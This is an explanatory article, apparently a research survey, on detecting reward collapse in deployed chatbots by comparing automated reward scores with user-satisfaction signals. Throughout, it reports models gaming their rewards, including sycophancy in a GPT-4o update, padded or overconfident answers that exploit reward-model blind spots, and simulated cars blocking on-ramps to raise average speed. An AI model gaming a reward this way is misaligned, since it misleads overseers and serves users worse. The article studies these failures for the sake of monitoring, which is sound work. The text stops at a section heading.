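# Detecting reward collapse in deployed language models by comparing automated rewards with user satisfaction

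## What is reward collapse, and how could user satisfaction reveal it?

Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models train those models to earn a high score. They can't pay people to grade every response, so a program computes the score. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the company's actual goal of serving users well. In a live product, reward collapse means that the score stops tracking that goal and holds steady or keeps rising while users get worse answers. An engineer who watches only the score would miss this, so the natural remedy is to also track user satisfaction through ratings, complaints, or how much of the model's text users keep.

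### How a reward shapes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models. The developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. During reinforcement learning, they give the model prompts, rate its responses, and update it to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They usually combine several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

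One common source of the ratings is a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences or reactions to predict how good a response is. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training pushes the reward model to give the chosen response the higher number. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe such a model for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It has the standard Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends on the difference between their scores $r$:

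$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Adding ten to every score leaves these predictions unchanged. An average reward of 3.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a chart that spans a change of reward model joins two unrelated scales.

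The rating can also come from a language model acting as judge, or from a fixed rule such as a set of software tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys reward models, judges and rules, and finds that all three share the weakness of compressing a complicated goal into something simpler. A reward model reduces many people's context-dependent preferences to one number. A judge has its own biases. A rule checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

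Developers seldom let a model chase the reward freely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from that copy. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers estimate it by sampling many responses from the trained model, dividing each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the frozen copy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and about 3 if a typical response has become twenty times as likely as it was. Researchers follow this number closely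 during training, and Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. But the divergence doesn't measure quality, since a model can improve while changing a lot or pick up a bad habit while changing very little.

Distance matters because of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Early in training, high rewards and good answers mostly go together. As training continues, the model also learns to earn high rewards in ways that don't make its answers better. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than before,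 and rare tokens (fragments of text) that happen to raise the reward model's score.

This is over-optimisation, which has to be detected differently from the more familiar problem of overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, so a held-back set of examples exposes it. An over-optimised model has become better at earning the reward, so its scores rise on validation data too, as the slides of RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* point out, while user satisfaction no longer tracks them. Detecting the fault therefore requires a measurement that doesn't come from the same reward model, however many test prompts that model grades.

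### From training to users

A newly trained model goes through several stages of testing before it is released to everyone. In offline tests, the developers run it on stored prompts and grade the results without involving users. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each candidate model at length. The developers then run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to the new model and others to the old one and compare the groups. Meta typically gave each group 10% of its traffic and compared the results over one week. Because the assignment is random, a school holiday or a news event affects both groups alike.

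If the test looks good, the company moves more users to the new model, often in steps. It may keep a holdback group of randomly chosen users on the old model so it can keep comparing the two models after launch. Returning users to an earlier version, called rollback, takes time in a large product. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to roll back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

People speak of "the reward" at every one of these stages, and they can mean three different numbers.

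The training reward is the average score that responses to the training prompts earn during reinforcement learning. A rise shows that the optimisation is working. This reward is computed only during training, so it cannot be used to monitor a deployed model.

After launch, a team can freeze the reward model's weights and use it to score a sample of live conversations. Any change in the average score must then come from the responses or the prompts. If students return in autumn with homework questions, for example, the average may shift even though the chatbot has not changed. Nie and colleagues control for this by having the new model and its predecessor answer the same prompts, which are drawn from user traffic and kept apart from the training data. They then measure how often the reward model prefers the new model's answer, and call this share the win rate. The reward model's blind spots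 remain, however, and if the same reward model also trained the chatbot, answers that exploit those blind spots will register as improvement.

The third number comes from a language-model judge, a general-purpose model given written instructions to grade replies. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) instructed two judges to rate each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 10 and return only the number. Meta used judges to measure narrower things, such as the percentage of responses that wrongly refuse a normal request. A judge that took no part in training offers some independence, but how much depends on the judge. When Abahana compared average scores between saved versions of small models, one judge's average rose while the other's fell in 14 of 31 comparisons.

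All three are automated reward metrics, scores computed without asking the user. Reward models and evaluation metrics differ mainly in how they are used. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that the two are similar enough that their research communities should share methods, but mostly do not. For monitoring, it matters which of the three scores a chart shows and whether the same scorer was also used to train the model.

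### Several meanings of "reward collapse"

Reward collapse has no settled definition. In a 2023 usage, it is a fault in the reward model itself, which, after training long enough on rankings, produces the same distribution of scores for every prompt. This is a problem because the right distribution depends on the prompt. Answers to a question about a country's capital are either right or wrong, so their scores should cluster at the two ends of the range, while scores for short stories should spread across it. The proposed fix changes the training objective according to the prompt and does not involve users.

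Other papers use the phrase for a training run that degenerates. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in fewer words. When the reward penalised long wrong answers as well as favouring short right ones, the model drifted toward outputs too short to reason in. Even a penalty one-thirtieth the size of the bonus for brevity was enough to cause this. Over 1,200 training steps, accuracy on a standard test fell from 88.8% to 65.8% and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. Lee and colleagues call this reward collapse and give a numerical criterion for it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term for a different failure, in which training breaks down quickly when samples cut from one long interaction share most of their text. It links this failure to a known pattern in which the rewards lose their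 variance. Methods that learn by comparing responses within a group learn little when every response earns the same reward.

In runs like these, the reward may crash along with everything else, which makes the failure visible. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run in which training accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both dropped to zero. A second attempt with the same random seeds did not collapse.

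However, the reward need not fall when a model collapses, so someone watching only the reward could mistake a collapsed run for the best one. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines training without correct answers, where a network earns reward by agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In the runs that collapse, the network ends up giving the same answer to every input. Its attempts then always agree, so the reward reaches its maximum of one, while accuracy falls to chance.

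That last pattern is the one that threatens a deployed product. From here on, "reward collapse" refers to its general form, in which the automated reward holds or rises while the quality that users receive falls. This definition covers any cause. Reward hacking, where the model raises the reward through behaviour that does not serve the goal, is one of several possible causes.

### The paired check

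User satisfaction might reveal a failure that the automated reward cannot. A user-satisfaction signal is anything users say or do that is evidence, even if weak, of whether the model served them well. The paired check compares this signal with an automated reward metric over the same period and for comparable users, and disagreement between the two is a warning. *Specification Gaming in Production AI Agents* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, likewise recommends that people who run AI agents investigate when the proxy improves while independent measures such as user satisfaction are flat or falling.

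Automated reward and user satisfaction can each rise or fall, which gives four combinations. Abahana sorts training results the same way, but with a language-model judge instead of users. The table shows his labels beside the usual interpretations.

| | Satisfaction up | Satisfaction down |
|---|---|---|
| Reward up | The model has probably improved, though both numbers can be wrong together. Abahana: "stable alignment". | The warning. The reward may have stopped tracking quality. Abahana: "reward hacking". |
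| Reward down | The reward leaves out something users value, or users enjoy something it rightly marks down, such as flattery. Abahana: "proxy under-alignment". | The model, or the service around it, has probably got worse. Abahana: "optimization collapse". |

The check is meant to catch the case in the top right cell. Meta ran into something close to it with the twelfth version of its chat model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred the new version's responses 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for versions that did well. In the A/B test, the measure of how regularly people used the characters rose by only 0.05%, and the measure of how much active users used them fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to the model overfitting the reward model. The automated results also included a sign of the problem, since the win rate on prompts from internal testers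 had dropped to 43.7%. These observations are valuable because they come from a live product, but they measure engagement rather than satisfaction, and a person who gets a good answer quickly may also use a chatbot less.

Abahana's label for this cell is too strong for a live service. His experiment keeps the prompts fixed and changes only the model, so a rising reward with a falling judge score has few other explanations. In a real product, satisfaction can also drop because the servers are slow or a new group of customers has arrived, so the cause still has to be investigated.

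Abahana's data also show that most comparisons fall outside the table. He trained models about the size of GPT-2, tiny by present standards, and made 1,920 comparisons between responses to the same prompt at two points in training. The reward rose and the judge's score fell in 127 cases. Both rose in 100, both fell in 99, and the reward fell while the judge's score rose in 122. Those four groups make up less than a quarter of the total. In 748 cases neither number changed, and in the remaining 724 only one did. Some of those 724 would matter a good deal in a product, because a flat reward with falling satisfaction is also reward collapse under the definition above. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the 127 warning cases dropped to 86. User ratings always fluctuate, so a working monitor has to define "up" and "down" as changes larger than chance would produce, over a stated period.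 No published study appears to have validated a complete monitor of this kind, with automatic rollback, on a live system.

The top left cell needs the most care because people stop investigating there. Averages can hide failures. In 3 of Abahana's 12 training settings, the average reward never rose while the average judge score fell, although this did happen on individual prompts. Similarly, a product can please most users slightly more while serving some much worse. Satisfaction is also itself a proxy. OpenAI's offline tests and A/B test both looked good for the GPT-4o update, but the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

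The automated reward and the measure of user satisfaction may also be based on the same kind of user feedback. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to select training examples. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its reward signals. If a company trains a model on thumbs-up data and then checks the result by counting thumbs-up, the two measures are no longer independent, and both will probably rise whether or not the answers have improved.

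## Why does a rising reward stop meaning better answers?

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still mislead developers who use it to train a language model. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, and some of these are unusual answers that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three answers to one prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a score for a feature that doesn't make an answer better.

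| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward correctly ranks the model's usual answers, A above B, but it is highest for C, the worst answer. Its correlation with quality across the model's whole output is still 0.88, because C is too rare to lower it much.

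The simplest way to optimise against a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. In this example, best-of-n sampling produces these averages.

| Answers sampled (n) | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four samples, selection mostly replaces B with A, so quality improves. With a hundred, at least one C appears 87% of the time, and the program picks it. The reward rises throughout, even though the program uses the same reward function and computes it correctly.

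### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this curve for a real language model would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, much as a company's reward model is a proxy for its users. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as they went.

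The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score $R$ for each method, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The starting model has a gold score of zero. The constant $a$ reflects how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and $b$ how much it loses as the distance grows. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it predicted runs with n up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

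Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ in the reinforcement-learning formula. The slope of the gold score is then $0.5 - 0.5\ln d$, which is zero at $d = e$ (about 2.72), where the score peaks. The table below shows the gold score from $d = 1$, through this peak, to $d = e^2$, where it falls to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so the last column sets it equal to $d$ for simplicity.

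| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.22 | 1.60 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 4.00 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 | 7.39 |

By the last row the language model is no better than when it started, and its proxy score is the highest in the table.

Both scores rise up to $d = 2.72$. A company that compared its reward with user satisfaction at every release up to that point would find agreement each time, but could not use that record to predict whether the two would agree at the next release. Past agreement only supports trusting the reward for models about as far from the starting point as those already checked.

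The point where the gold score starts to fall is also easy to miss. Between $d = 1.6$ and $d = 4$, the gold score stays within a tenth of its peak while the proxy score rises by a factor of two and a half. If user satisfaction followed the gold score, the earliest sign of trouble would be a plateau, well before a drop large enough for a noisy survey to detect.

These results are simulated, and the gold model is itself a reward model, so it may share weaknesses with the proxies. Gao and colleagues also point out that human labels can differ from what people actually want, for example when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do the job. Their simulation leaves out this problem because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

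### Why quality falls, and when

Random error in the reward isn't enough to produce the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly means choosing answers with lucky errors, and the expected true gain is

$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of true score}}{\text{variance of true score} + \text{variance of error}}$$

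If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement on average, so more optimisation still helps. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse on the kinds of answers that training favours. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the optimised answers are unlike the ones the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

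A better reward model delays the fall in the gold score. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $a$ was about the same for reward models of every size, while $b$ was smaller for larger ones. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

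How far a given amount of data lets developers go is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, moving the model further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes this a harsh limit, since ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3. A company that keeps training against the same stock of preference data should therefore expect its reward to become less informative, even if the reward model was good to begin with.

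The KL divergence at which a monitor should raise an alarm depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one is little help in setting a limit for the other. Penalising KL divergence didn't help in their experiments. It limited how far the model moved and had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

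True quality doesn't always rise and then fall as a model is optimized against a reward. That pattern does extend to direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to them, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and got half the error of a quadratic curve. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it can't make quality fall. The paper also cites an analysis of selection methods in which true quality, depending on the conditions, can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A monitor that waits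 for a rise followed by a fall would miss a model that gets worse from its first update.

### A definition based on lost correlation

The example with answers A, B and C had a proxy that correlated well with quality until someone optimised it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this pattern the definition of reward hacking. Their definition has two parts, and both refer to a starting model, or more generally to some baseline way of behaving:

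1. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward on the behaviour of the starting model.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting model did.

The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for being wrong, its answers would get worse, but nobody would call that hacking. The second condition sets a threshold, so a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues, was based on whether a proxy was "unhackable", a condition that Laidlaw and colleagues consider far too strict to be useful.

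One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal the problem.

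The same thing happened in all five of their test environments, including one with a language model, where a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The starting model's true reward averaged 16.37. Optimising the proxy without restraint lowered that average to 9.16, while optimising with the usual KL penalty, at its best setting, raised it to 16.81.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement the original correlation can guarantee. Write $\Delta$ for the gain in average reward over the starting model, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a reward on the starting model's responses, and $r$ for the correlation. Then

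$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the model has moved. For single replies, it is the average, over the trained model's responses, of how many times more likely each response has become, minus one. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the formula guarantees a real improvement only while $\chi^2$ is below about 5.3. At the peak of the worked curve above, where the KL divergence was 7.4, $\chi^2$ would be at least 1,600. The true reward may still be improving at that distance, but the correlation measured at the start no longer guarantees it.

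*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking both the proxy reward and its correlation with an independent quality signal. The prompts can stay the same from month to month, but the responses have to come from the current model, because if a frozen reward model scores the same stored responses, the correlation will be the same every time.

The threshold in the second condition is too lenient for a live product. On the worked curve, reward hacking in this sense begins only beyond $d = 7.39$, after the model has lost everything it gained. Answers would have been getting worse for users since $d = 2.72$. A company would want to compare each release with its best earlier version, and reward collapse as defined here covers the whole decline from $d = 2.72$ onward.

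### Retraining the reward model

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect preferences on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Developers call this iterated or iterative RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply for it. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances from each round add up, then splitting the journey into $k$ rounds gives

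$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

In the worked example, four rounds would move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. Gao and colleagues expected this pattern to stop holding at some number of rounds and left the question to future experiments.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports such an experiment, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over four rounds, over-optimisation tended to shrink and the gold score rose. Combining the preference data from every round worked much better than the alternatives. But for most methods the improvements became smaller after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Retraining therefore helped, but far less than the fourfold gain expected from the formula.

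Retraining the reward model can also go wrong, because the language model now influences what the reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. Training raises the sum, so it pushes the language model towards better responses and also towards responses with large positive errors. The reward model then trains on data from this altered language model. Even if that corrects those errors, the language model has meanwhile moved towards other kinds of responses for which the reward model has little data, and the process repeats. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse. In the worst case, feedback on the overrated responses reinforces the errors.

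They analyse this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model leads by producing the data, and the reward model follows by fitting it. An ideal leader would take the follower's response into account, so the correct gradient adds a "parameter-steering" term to the ordinary gradient. Standard training omits this term, which accounts for how the language model's current responses will change the later reward model.

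Their fix, foresighted policy optimisation, restores an approximation of it. It lowers the scores of responses that the reward model overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates. Since nobody knows the true value of a response, one version estimates the reward model's error from how its predictions changed between its last two updates. If a response's score falls after retraining, the older reward model probably overrated it.

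Gauthier and colleagues tested two versions of the correction on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, over 500 rounds of updates. Another language model supplied the preferences, and a third judged the final answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the version that used the true preferences beat standard training in 63% of comparisons. The version that only used changes in the reward model won 55%, with ties in almost half of all cases. This shows that the correction helps, but not whether standard training made answers worse than they were at the start, because the comparisons were only between trained models. The clearer evidence of collapse comes from a toy simulation with a known optimum, in which standard training approached the optimum and then drifted away.

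The two retraining studies are compatible. Gauthier and colleagues found in further simulations that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true goal, and in their language-model test they retrained only the reward model's final layer. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training on all the data collected so far. Neither group tested a live product with real users.

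A company that regularly retrains its reward model on user data therefore can't treat a new reward model as proof that the reward is sound again. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the steering term left over after training might reveal alignment collapse in a deployed system without any measure of true quality, but they haven't built a detector that uses it.

### Telling over-optimisation from overfitting

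An over-optimised model also scores well on new prompts, so a held-back set of examples isn't enough to detect over-optimisation. It helps to ask which part of the process has gone wrong, because each fault needs a different comparison.

| What has gone wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Overfitting: the language model does well only on prompts like those it trained on | The same reward model, applied to other prompts |
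| Over-optimisation: the language model exploits errors peculiar to one reward model | A second reward model trained on separate labels |
| Over-optimisation: the labels themselves favour something that doesn't help users | Evidence from outside the labelling process, such as whether the user's problem was solved |

Bai and colleagues made the comparison in the second row, and Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* reproduces their experiment. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the reward models to train a language model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. A company can run this check before release without involving users. But both halves came from the same collection of preferences, so if the labellers liked long answers, both reward models would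 give long answers higher scores, and their agreement would be little evidence that the answers were better.

The faults can occur together. Meta's twelfth chat model did much better on prompts from user traffic than on prompts from internal testers, which looks like overfitting to one kind of prompt. But that doesn't explain its poor engagement results among users, since it had done well on their kind of prompt.

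### What over-optimised answers look like

The usual symptoms are extra length, heavy formatting, a confident or authoritative tone, and excessive politeness or agreement. Wang and colleagues call these traits "survivor features" because the reward still reflects them after a complicated human judgement has been reduced to a single number. They are also easier for a model to produce than better reasoning.

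Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, and tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. As the reward climbed steadily, the average answer grew from 107 words to 193, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

Most of that fall occurred because responses were cut off before they reached an answer. The model had to put its answer on the last line, within a limit of 256 tokens, and its responses grew until they hit the limit. The share that contained a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The trained model answered roughly 35 questions and got 65.7% of them right, but that sample is too small to show whether its legal reasoning had changed. The correlation between the reward and correctness stayed near zero during training, so this reward was hardly a proxy in Laidlaw's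 sense. The experiment shows what the symptoms look like, and that a company whose model's answers are getting longer should check whether they are being cut off.

The symptoms are useful early clues because a program can count them without asking anyone. Length is the easiest to count, and Sahoo and Shenk's score for lawyerly style turned out to measure almost nothing but length. But a longer answer may be better, and an answer of normal length may be bad. Correcting for length during training didn't fix over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and may have made it worse. Checks on appearance have a similar weakness. In Sahoo and Shenk's audit, every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed a test of whether it looked real, but that test can't show whether the case exists.

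## Which signals show whether users are satisfied?

Evidence that an answer helped has to come from users, either from what they tell the company or from what they do after reading the answer. Most users don't respond when asked, and those who do may differ from the rest, a problem survey researchers call non-response. Evidence from behavior covers nearly everyone but takes weeks to arrive.

### Ratings, choices and surveys

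Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. A click arrives within moments and refers to one specific answer, but few people click. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The rate for ChatGPT seems to be lower still. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one in 10,000 conversations over a year and found about 60,000 rated answers that the user had followed with another message. Given ChatGPT's traffic in that period, this is something like 0.1% of messages.

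Of the ChatGPT ratings, 86% were thumbs-up, but this may overstate user satisfaction because people seem to click when they are pleased and complain in words when they aren't. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a week of traffic from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A change in the share of thumbs-up is therefore more informative than its level, though a change may only mean that different people are clicking.

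Emoji reactions, like thumbs, arrive quickly but are rare. Meta's users put a Love reaction on about 0.1% of messages. Reactions may also measure something narrower than thumbs do, since a joke can get a heart more easily than a correct answer about tax.

In a side-by-side choice, the service shows a user two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The company decides how often to ask and gets the answer immediately. Because both responses answer the same user's prompt, an unusually hard question can't make only one of them look worse. But one response wins even if both are bad, and users who skip the question leave no record. The setting also matters, because people come to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing anonymous models, to test the models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe its conversations as shorter than those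 of people doing everyday tasks, with more edge cases and ill-defined requests.

Even careful readers often disagree about which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators made this choice and could also answer "about the same". Two annotators gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, and 65.1% of the time when neither chose "about the same". The annotators were guessing at someone else's satisfaction, so the users themselves might have been more consistent.

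Surveys can ask users about their whole experience and the reasons for their opinions. *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (2024) reports a survey that followed a trial of Microsoft's office assistant. The 171 participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.13 out of 10 on average. The seven who answered 0 or 1 generally disagreed that it saved them time. A survey like this comes weeks after most of the answers it covers, so it can't easily show which model update caused a change in satisfaction. It also misses people who don't respond, and a single score leaves out much of what respondents think. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about a chat they had just had, and their ratings were only weakly correlated with the sentiment of their interview answers.

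Users may give a low rating because of a problem outside the model. *ENCO* (2024) describes a workplace assistant that looks up company documents before it answers. Of the responses rated one star or less, 44% had a documentation problem, such as a search that returned irrelevant documents, so retraining the model would do little for those users.

### What users do next

Users also give unprompted feedback in their next message. Liu and colleagues use a classification that separates praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying so and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

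Nam and colleagues found far less feedback than Liu and colleagues did. Their classifier detected negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Part of the difference is that the two groups counted different things. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot was incomplete, even though the tone is neutral. A company that tracks only tone will miss many polite requests for corrections.

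This signal arrives with the user's next message, so it is missing when the user doesn't send one. A third of the conversations in the Google study consisted of a single user message, and those users may have left satisfied or given up. Sessions with the workplace assistant in *ENCO* averaged 2.2 rounds, which leaves little follow-up text to read.

Follow-up messages are also ambiguous. *BoRP* (2026) scores users' acceptance of an answer from 1 for insults or total rejection to 5 for strong praise. A logically related follow-up question earns a 4, on the assumption that the user accepted the answer and wants to go further, but the same question could mean that the answer was incomplete. Conversation length is ambiguous too. In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones, so a product team that treats long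 conversations as a success would count some frustrated users as satisfied.

Writing and coding tools can record whether people keep the model's work. The tools know within seconds whether a user accepts a suggestion, but measures of how much of the model's code survives, such as the kept-edit rate of the AI code editor Cursor, take longer. Every suggestion produces a data point without a user rating. Nam and colleagues point out that acceptance works well for autocomplete and poorly for chat, where a user may read an explanation and have nothing to accept. Acceptance also misses text that people copy into another program. Code with a hidden bug can stay in place for months, and a user may delete good code because the plan changed.

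Customer-service chatbots have another signal, human escalation, which is a request for a human agent or a handover to one. It usually occurs within the same conversation and marks a point where the chatbot couldn't finish the job. The escalation rate depends heavily on product design, since a company that hides the option will record fewer requests. Some escalations are correct, for example when only a person may approve a refund. The count excludes people who give up or who leave with a wrong answer they believe.

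Return visits cover all the users whom a company can recognise, including those who never click or complain, but the company has to wait for them. Nam and colleagues compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether that developer came back in the following four. They found a correlation of 0.15, so sentiment accounts for about 2% of the variation in who returned. People stop using a tool for many reasons, such as a change of project, and a return visit doesn't show which earlier answer was good.

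### Errors that users don't notice

All of these signals depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. *GAUGE* (2026) tested how well satisfaction indicates success, using AI agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user while a program checks the outcome. Three people independently rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction without knowing the outcomes. A successful transcript scored higher than a failed one only 44% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

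In another test, the researchers made one agent worse in steps. The verified success score collapsed, but satisfaction stayed flat. Among the transcripts from the degraded versions, the annotators gave their highest rating, 4.6 out of 7, to one that broke off mid-task.

This is the reverse of reward collapse, because the automated score was right and satisfaction was misleading. A company that trusted satisfaction whenever the two disagreed would have kept the worse agent. Not every product has an automated score this good, since a program can check whether a booking exists more easily than whether advice was sound. The annotators only read transcripts, whereas a real customer would eventually discover that the booking didn't exist and might then complain or stop using the service. These slower signals could catch some failures that ratings miss at the time. Other failures may never be discovered,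 because a user may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, as Nam and colleagues note, or prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one.

### Estimating satisfaction from conversation text

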